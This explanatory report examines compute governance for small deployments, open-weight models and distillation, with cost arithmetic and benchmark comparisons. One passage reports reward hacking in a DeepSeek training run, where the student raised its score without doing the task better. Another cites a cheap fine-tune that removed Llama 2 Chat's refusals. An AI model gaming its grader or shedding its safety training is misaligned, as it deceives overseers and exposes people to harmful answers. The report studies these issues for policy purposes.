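# Compute governance for small deployments, open-weight models and large inference users

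## What is compute governance, and what does it assume?

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power that AI systems need. A government might count the specialised chips in a country, restrict who can buy them, or require a company to report when it uses a very large number of them at once. Most rules so far concern the making of AI models, especially very large ones. Policymakers have done much less about small models, models that anyone can download, and customers who run someone else's model on a huge scale. Whether governments can oversee those cases effectively through computing power is disputed.

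### Training a model and running it

In this field, "compute" is short for "computing power" and can mean either the chips or the amount of calculation they do. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a job. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

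A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters (or weights), and a recipe for combining them with an input. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. In post-training, the developer then trains the model on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning), to make it more useful and to teach it to refuse some requests. Post-training has usually taken far less compute than pre-training. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs.

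Two rules of thumb give the compute for training and for inference. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training data:

- Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.
- Inference takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives both the 2 and the 6 from the structure of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Running the model takes two operations per parameter per token because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains. Training adds a backward pass to this forward pass, to work out how to change the parameters. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter per token, twice as many as the forward pass, because it computes corrections for the inputs to each layer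 as well as for the weights. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters in use. The rules leave out the computation that relates each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this computation equals the 2N term when the text's length in tokens is about twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). For a width of 8,192, that is roughly 98,000 tokens, so the 2N rule works well for short exchanges but underestimates the computation for very long ones.

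Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that is now a common unit of measurement, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a real job achieves 30 per cent of that peak, training would take one chip about 670 years, or 10,000 chips about 25 days. A thousand-token answer from the finished model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about half a second of arithmetic on one chip.

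A single answer takes little compute, but the total grows with use. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so inference overtakes training once the model has handled three times as many tokens as its training data held. For the example model that is 45 trillion tokens, which 100 million users drawing 1,500 tokens a day would reach in 300 days. Companies use large amounts of compute for both. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of the 2024 research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that published estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final pre-training run,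 so they leave out such experiments. In its full sense, the term covers all the FLOP used to make a model.

### Why compute looked governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the founding case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. They start from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is very hard to take back once published. For example, the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and according to the report, four properties make it feasible to oversee them.

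AI chips are detectable, at least in large numbers. A cluster for training a leading model holds tens of thousands of chips, and 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. They are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory, and very few firms make them.

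The AI chip supply chain remains concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC needs for this. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025.

Compute governance assumes that compute substantially affects what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute, if used well, therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Developers have found gains of this size worth paying for. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest run it knows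 of, for xAI's Grok 4, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (It has little data on closed models since early 2025, so larger runs may well have happened.) Training compute is less closely tied to practical ability than to prediction error. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the skill then appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Sastry and colleagues also argued that a rule about very large amounts of compute could reach the most powerful models and spare nearly everyone else. They estimated that renting enough cloud compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost at least $100 million in 2024, far more than any university laboratory or start-up could afford. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips.

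### The main instruments

Governments have tried or considered four ways of putting this into practice.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties, such as reporting the model or testing it for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets the best-known one, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Defenders of thresholds mostly present them as a way to select models for closer examination, not as a measure of danger.

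Export controls restrict who can buy chips and the machines for making them. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the policy several times. Smugglers evade the controls, and Epoch AI estimates that they brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

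Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, would make compute providers verify who their large customers are. Compute providers are companies that rent out chips, typically cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft.

The remaining idea is to build controls into the chips. For example, a chip could count its own operations or stop working when its licence expires. Most of these controls are still being designed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that on-chip counting still requires research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with four more years before enough of the world's chips had it.

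### Three assumptions

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes compute governance as it stands as "a governance of training". The description fits thresholds best, but the wider approach leans the same way. Oversight of training protects the public only to the extent that three things are true:

- A model needs a very large training run to become dangerous.
- Very large training runs happen in a few places, where a regulator can see them.
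- Controlling a model's developer is enough to control how people use the model.

Sastry and colleagues qualified all three themselves. On the size of the training run, they pointed to AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. It took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the compute of a general model like GPT-4. A specialised model with a harmful purpose might need as little compute. Matching a given general model also gets cheaper over time. According to the estimates in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, and Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. If both trends continue and their effects multiply, the cost of training to a fixed level of ability falls about 37-fold in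 three years. A developer can cut the cost further by training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or can improve a small model's results by using more compute each time it runs (inference scaling).

The 2024 report responds that the most capable models will still come from the few companies that can afford the most compute. How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Watching the largest training runs remains sensible if the danger depends on who has the best model, as in a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, more people can reach that level each year, and watching the largest runs identifies only the first to do so.

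There is better evidence that large runs happen in few places. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which could in principle keep records for a regulator.

A satellite can photograph a data centre, but only the operator, or the customer renting the chips, can tell whether a training run the size of GPT-4's is under way inside. GPT-4 was among the most capable models in the world in 2023, and by the end of 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 such runs in a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The leading laboratories are also not the only organisations with a lot of chips.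 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably accounted for under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest goes to uses such as recommendation systems, smaller developers and, probably, running models that anyone can download.

### What changes when the weights are public

The assumption about developers holds best for a closed model. The developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents and sells only the outputs, usually through an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers). A company that sells access this way, called a model provider, can refuse a request, record it or close the customer's account, and a regulator with authority over the company can require it to do so.

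The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. People who run a copy on their own machines send no requests to the developer, so it cannot refuse or record them, and it cannot recall the copies. Users may also be able to remove the model's safety training. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used $200 and a single chip to fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 Chat to stop refusing, after which it answered the great majority of harmful requests. Such models can also now run on more ordinary hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives the example of the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which circulated with smaller versions and compressed copies for use on personal computers.

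Sastry and colleagues conceded that compute governance "will be less effective at governing small deployments", especially when the weights are easy to get, and they recommended excluding consumer hardware, largely to protect privacy. They argued that because one copy of a model runs on so little compute that nobody can reliably find every copy, regulating deployment is not enough, and governments must also act earlier, during training. That is a good reason to monitor training, but it also means that when a dangerous model comes out of a small training run, or its weights are already public, the main safeguard has already failed, and compute offers only weak means of controlling what happens next.

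They did allow that compute governance might help identify who has or uses the largest inference capacities. The 2N rule gives a reason for caution, because even a heavy user may need few chips. A customer who draws a billion tokens a day from the 70-billion-parameter model above uses 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. That would keep five or six H100s busy at 30 per cent of peak speed, or several dozen if the service runs at a tenth of that efficiency. So few chips would be hard to notice among the hundreds of thousands in a large data centre, though the billion tokens would stand out in the accounts of the model provider that sold them.

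## How can capability be passed to a cheaper model?

A heavy user might buy a billion tokens a day from a model provider and could use them for distillation, which means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student's training run can be thousands of times smaller than the teacher's, so a regulator who watched only the largest runs would miss it. How far this undermines compute governance depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student gains.

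### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary pre-training, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The original form of distillation, which *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes, replaces that one correct token with the teacher's full set of probabilities. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability for token v, and q(v) for the student's. The loss at each position in the text is then

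−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a text begins "The builders made the bridge out of", and the teacher gives 90 per cent to "steel", 8 per cent to "stone" and 2 per cent to "wood". A student that gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent has a loss of about 0.60. The lowest possible loss is about 0.38, which the student reaches when its probabilities equal the teacher's. A single example therefore gives the student information about stone and wood as well as steel, while ordinary text contains only the word its writer chose.

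A confident teacher gives unlikely tokens so little probability that they barely affect the loss. The developer can give them more weight by raising the temperature, τ, which means raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they add up to one. With τ = 2, the teacher's 90, 8 and 2 per cent become about 69, 21 and 10. The developer applies the same change to the student's probabilities. A higher temperature also weakens the training signal by a factor of τ², so the developer multiplies the loss by τ². *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* recommends averaging this loss with the ordinary one, because a small student typically cannot match the teacher exactly and it helps if the student errs towards the right answer.

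Developers who own both models can use distillation during pre-training. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) name Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that have gained from it, though they also cite researchers who found that it made models worse. To work out when it helps, they trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well the students predicted ordinary text. Distillation produced better students than ordinary pre-training when the training budget was small, but ordinary pre-training always caught up given a large enough budget, and larger students needed a larger budget for this to happen. A better teacher could also produce a worse student, because beyond a certain point the teacher's predictions were too hard for the student to imitate.

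Distillation outperformed ordinary training only if a teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer who has no teacher and wants only one student gets a better model by spending the whole compute budget on training that model in the ordinary way. The saving therefore comes from compute that somebody has already spent. Good teachers still require large training runs, but every later developer with access to a teacher needs less compute to train a capable model.

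### Learning from the teacher's text

A model provider's API normally returns only text, so the customer trains the student on that text with the ordinary loss, as though a person had written it. In principle, this teaches the student the same thing as training on the teacher's full probabilities. The teacher picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so if it finished the sentence about the bridge 100 times, it would write "steel" about 90 times, "stone" about 8 times and "wood" about twice. Averaged over many samples, the ordinary loss on the teacher's text equals the full distillation loss at τ = 1. Sampled text is noisier than the full probabilities, so the student needs more of it.

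Training on the teacher's text also has practical advantages. The teacher and student can divide words into tokens differently, and the developer can discard the teacher's bad answers before training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that "distillation" strictly means only the first method, but the industry now uses the word for both.

A well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers turned the model's outputs into training data. They had an intermediate version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. Where no simple rule could check an answer, they had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare it with a reference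 answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects. They then trained six smaller open-weight models on the collection, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family.

Guo and colleagues report training the R1 students only on the teacher's text, although Epoch AI says the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The students' results are therefore a fair guide to what an API customer could achieve, as long as the API shows the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answer. A provider that hides the reasoning withholds much of what the students learned from.

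Some copying happens without anyone buying access to the teacher model. Guo and colleagues found that the web pages in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that V3 may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. They say they did not include such text deliberately. A provider could not detect this kind of copying from its records, because the developer never has to send the teacher model a request.

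### Fine-tuning, adapters and reinforcement learning

Training a model on a teacher's text is a form of supervised fine-tuning. People can also write the example responses, but Guo and colleagues found that models trained on a good teacher's responses consistently outperformed models trained on human-written data.

Memory often limits fine-tuning more than arithmetic does. In a common set-up, fine-tuning every parameter takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its latest correction and the running averages that steady the corrections. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 512 gigabytes, more than six H100s can hold at 80 gigabytes each.

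Adapter methods avoid most of this. The most popular, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose a weight matrix W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (5,000 by 16) and A (16 by 5,000), so an input x produces Wx + BAx instead of Wx. The developer trains only the 160,000 numbers in B and A, 0.64 per cent as many as in W. The frozen weights of the 32-billion-parameter model take about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one H100, and quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) shrinks them further. After training, the developer can add BA to W, and the finished model then takes no more compute to run than the original.

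LoRA saves less arithmetic than memory. Training still has to run every token through the model and pass corrections back through every layer. It skips only the calculation of corrections to the frozen weights, so it takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. Because an adapter has so few adjustable numbers, it is probably better suited to changing how a model behaves than to adding a large body of new knowledge.

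In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own answers rather than copying supplied ones. A grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In DeepSeek's version, the student answers each question 16 times, and each answer gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same score, and the student learns nothing from the question. A weak student therefore gains little from reinforcement learning on hard questions, though it could still learn from a teacher's worked solutions.

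A short program can grade answers in maths and programming. For other tasks, the teacher model can grade them, either by comparing an answer with a reference answer or by picking the better of two answers. Guo and colleagues used V3 in both ways. To judge helpfulness, they had it compare each pair of answers four times, varying the order to cancel any bias towards the first answer. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a separate scoring model on them.

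Training a student against a scoring model can lead to reward hacking, in which the student learns to raise its score without doing the task better. In one DeepSeek run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The team therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. They found model graders much more reliable when there was a short correct answer to check against, so a teacher model is a reliable grader mostly where the developer already knows the answers.

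### What the R1 students kept and lost

Guo and colleagues tested the students on four sets of problems. AIME 2024 is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 questions, and MATH-500 contains 500 mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond contains doctorate-level science questions, each with four answer options. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. The figures are the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt, averaged over many attempts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that does not reason at length, is included for comparison.

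| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

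The largest Qwen student kept 87 to 97 per cent of the score of its teacher, R1, on every test. How much ability a small student appears to keep depends heavily on the test. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH-500 but 26 per cent on LiveCodeBench. It scored about three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower than GPT-4o in science and programming. Its 33.8 per cent on GPQA, a science test, is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

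The training data favoured mathematics and coding tests. Mathematics and code made up about 92 per cent of the tokens, and the category for science questions about 1 per cent, based on the number of examples in each subject multiplied by their average length. The two smallest Qwen students also started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics. Their high mathematics scores are therefore expected, and are weak evidence of general ability.

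The AIME scores need care because each question is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the 14-billion-parameter student 25 times on the same questions, and its score ranged from 56.7 to 80.0. It averaged about 70, which agrees with DeepSeek's figure. It averaged only about 51 on the 2025 competition, which took place after DeepSeek had released the students. The 2025 questions may have been harder, or some of the 2024 questions may have leaked into the training data in reworded form. Guo and colleagues say their filters could not rule out such leaks for older tests.

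Distillation from a teacher gave better results for less work than reinforcement learning alone when Guo and colleagues tried both on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, against 72.6 for the distilled version, and it also trailed on the other three tests. At 512 answers per step, it had to write more than five million answers, over six times the number of examples in the distillation set.

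### What the copying cost

The 6ND rule gives the compute for making such a student. Take a round 4 billion tokens of teacher output and the 32-billion-parameter model:

- One pass through the teacher's text takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Pre-training the base model on 18 trillion tokens took 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²), or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The second figure is 4,500 times the first. DeepSeek's actual data was about 4.3 billion tokens, and the team trained on it two or three times, so training used between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even the higher estimate is less than a thousandth of the pre-training compute and about 1/4,000 of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether a regulator should add the base model's compute is a legal question.

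At 30 per cent of peak speed, this training would take 1,500 to 2,300 H100-hours, or two to three days on a cluster of 32 chips. It would cost $3,000 to $4,600 at $2 per chip-hour, the rate that Guo and colleagues assume for a similar chip. Producing the teacher's answers took about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, and the team also used that data to train R1 itself. A small company could afford all of this, and so could many individuals.

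Training on far more teacher output would still take little compute compared with pre-training. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of training on outputs from its model Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Training the same student once on that much text would take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.6 per cent of the compute used to pre-train it.

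These small figures cover only the last step. DeepSeek pre-trained R1's own base model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters in use at a time, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter student's base model had taken slightly more. DeepSeek needed little compute to make the student only because Alibaba had already pre-trained that base model and published the weights. Running the student takes only slightly less arithmetic than running R1, since it uses 32 billion parameters per token and R1 uses 37 billion. It needs much less memory, because a machine running R1 must store all 671 billion of its parameters. The smaller students need much less arithmetic and memory, but they also lost the most ability.

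### How much compute distillation saves

The cost of copying does not show how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without a teacher. Epoch AI considers this question for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, including many Chinese and open-weight developers. It tentatively guesses that distillation lets such a company get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It expects much larger savings for narrow skills.

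The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is thin. On GPQA, the R1 students appear to match models with several times their pre-training compute, and on mathematics problems they appear to match models with orders of magnitude more. Since the same students produced both figures, at least one must be a poor measure of general ability. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so that saving is an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the gap is much wider on some benchmarks. The Olmo 3 saving is measured in tokens and the mini models'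 saving in parameters, and neither is easy to convert into FLOP.

Epoch AI gives several reasons to doubt that distillation could close a ten-fold gap. One is that small students lose breadth. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. The R1 results support this at a much smaller ratio, since the 1.5-billion-parameter student uses 25 times fewer parameters per token than R1 and falls far behind it in science and code. Another reason is that developers may tune distilled models to popular benchmarks, which would make the models look better than they are. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling many facts.

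The leading companies could also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. This would limit what a student model can learn, because it needs access to a teacher model, but the companies would lose sales.

The remaining reason is that imitation alone does not seem to be enough. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, so Epoch AI expects that companies with little compute will still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But this may not be a high barrier for a company that only wants to catch up. DeepSeek reports that R1's post-training, including data preparation, took 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000 at the same rental price. A cluster of 32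 chips would need about six months for this, but a well-funded start-up could rent enough chips to do it in weeks. The figure leaves out the base model and failed experiments, and frontier reinforcement learning runs may have grown a lot since.

The several-fold saving from distillation roughly equals what developers gain from a year or two of better algorithms. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that put this gain at two- to six-fold a year. The two savings partly overlap, since distillation is itself one of the improvements in method. Even so, the comparison suggests that for broad ability, distillation lets a cheap model reach a given level sooner, perhaps by a year or so, but does not let cheap models catch up with the most capable ones.

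The effect of distillation on a single dangerous skill is harder to judge. Distillation works unusually well for mathematics and competitive programming because a developer can check the teacher's answers automatically and keep only the right ones. No simple rule can check a laboratory protocol, and dangerous work in biology depends on factual knowledge, which small student models tend to lose. But someone who wants only one skill can ignore the student's other losses, and can start from the largest open-weight model their machines can run.

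## What can run on modest hardware, and how far behind the frontier is it?

The largest model a machine can run depends mainly on how much fast memory it has. To write a token, a chip must read every parameter it uses for that token, and it can do this quickly only if the weights are in the memory attached to the chip. The weights take up this many gigabytes (GB):

parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

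Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB of memory. At 4 bits each it takes 16 GB and fits on a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost under $2,500 in 2025. A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 GB at 4 bits, so it would need 16 of these cards.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) describes it as by far the largest open-weight model at that date.

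| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that holds the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | Many laptops |
| Medium model | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | One gaming card |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | Five H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Eighteen H100s |

Few people could buy 18 H100s, but a small company could rent them for about $36 an hour at Guo and colleagues' rate of $2 per chip-hour. "Modest hardware" can therefore mean a cluster of a few dozen AI chips, which can run the best open-weight models, or a single gaming card, which can run only much smaller ones that are further behind the frontier (the best models available at a given time).

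### Working memory and speed

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For each token so far, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new token. The size of this store, the KV cache, is

2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens

Epoch AI used this kind of arithmetic in August 2025 to work out the largest model that one gaming card can run. It allowed about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GB for the supporting software. It counted 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5, because 4-bit formats store some extra numbers. On these assumptions, a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 26 GB, which fits on the RTX 5090 but not on its predecessor, the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. Epoch AI put the limits at about 27 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the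 RTX 5090.

Long texts lower these limits. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then take about 16 GB. This would leave room on the RTX 5090 for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Models that share keys and values between parts of a layer need a smaller cache. For example, a 64-layer model that stores 1,024 numbers per key, at one byte each, needs only 2.6 GB for 20,000 tokens.

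Speed depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB per second, so a 32-billion-parameter model that occupies 17 GB can write at most about 100 tokens per second for a single user. If a model's weights do not fit in the chip's memory, the owner can keep some or all of them in the computer's ordinary memory, which holds more but is read at only about 90 GB per second on a typical desktop. With all its weights there, the same 32-billion-parameter model would write about five tokens per second, which is tolerable for a short answer but very slow for a long chain of reasoning.

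### Quantisation, pruning and mixtures of experts

Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its weights. The developer divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight. Suppose the largest weight in a block of 64 is 0.14. With 4 bits the whole numbers can run from −7 to 7, so the scale is 0.14 ÷ 7, or 0.02. A weight of 0.053 is stored as 3, which the chip converts back to 0.06. The error is 0.007, and the largest possible error in the block is 0.01. With 8 bits the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, and the largest possible error falls to about 0.0006. A 16-bit scale shared by 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit of storage per weight.

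A single very large weight stretches the scale and makes the rounding coarser for its whole block. Better methods store such weights separately, or run sample text through the model and choose the rounding that changes its outputs least. Models usually lose very little quality at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4, and the loss grows quickly below that. Epoch AI treats 4 bits as the common choice for gaming cards and warns that more extreme quantisation tends to reduce output quality a lot.

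Pruning removes parameters. A developer who deletes 16 of a model's 64 layers saves about a quarter of both the memory and the arithmetic, but usually has to train the model further to repair the damage, often by distillation from the original. Setting scattered weights to zero does less damage but saves less memory, because the file must record where the zeros are. If half the weights in a 4-bit model are zero and each weight has a one-bit marker showing whether it is zero, the average weight takes 3 bits, which saves only a quarter of the memory.

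Models with a mixture-of-experts design, such as DeepSeek-R1, use only some of their parameters for each token. In each layer, a small routing network selects a few groups of parameters, called experts. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need different experts. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. It needs slightly more memory than a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token, but about a tenth of the arithmetic. It also reads only about 1.6 GB per token, so even a desktop computer's ordinary memory is in theory fast enough to generate more than 50 tokens per second. Keeping weights in ordinary memory is therefore much more practical than with older designs.

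### How far behind is a single gaming card?

Epoch AI's August 2025 study found that the best models that fit on one gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. Epoch AI picked out the strongest open-weight models below its size limits, fitted a straight line to their scores over time, fitted another to the frontier models' scores, and measured the average distance between the lines in months. It did this for four measures of ability:

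- On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the lag was 7.4 months.
- On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it was 7.3 months.
- On an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, it was 6.3 months.
- On LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, it was 12.4 months.

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, is typical of the GPQA results. It scored 74 per cent in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75. Epoch AI attributes the short lag partly to distillation, and also to better gaming cards and to open-weight models growing in scale as fast as frontier models.

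The lag for someone at home is probably longer than the one Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI took its scores from leaderboards and developers' reports, which normally test a model at the precision its developer published. The owner of a gaming card would have to run most of these models at 4 bits, and any loss from quantisation would add to the measured lag. Epoch AI also thinks that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this, since developers cannot prepare for its questions as easily as for a fixed test. However, owners who accept slow answers can run models above Epoch AI's size limits, which would shorten the lag modestly.

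Scores from 2026 suggest that the lag has not shrunk much. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Qwen 3.5 Flash, which is small enough to fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 and was released in April 2025, so the frontier had passed the smaller model's level at least ten months earlier. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model far too large for a gaming card, scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 had passed that level. These are single comparisons with wide margins of error (141 to 151 for Qwen 3.5 Flash), but they suggest that restricting a model to one card adds several months to its lag.

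### Open-weight models of any size

Most published figures for the "open-weight lag" compare the best open-weight model of any size with the best closed one, regardless of the hardware needed to run them. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average lag since the start of that year at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

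The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recomputed the index from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

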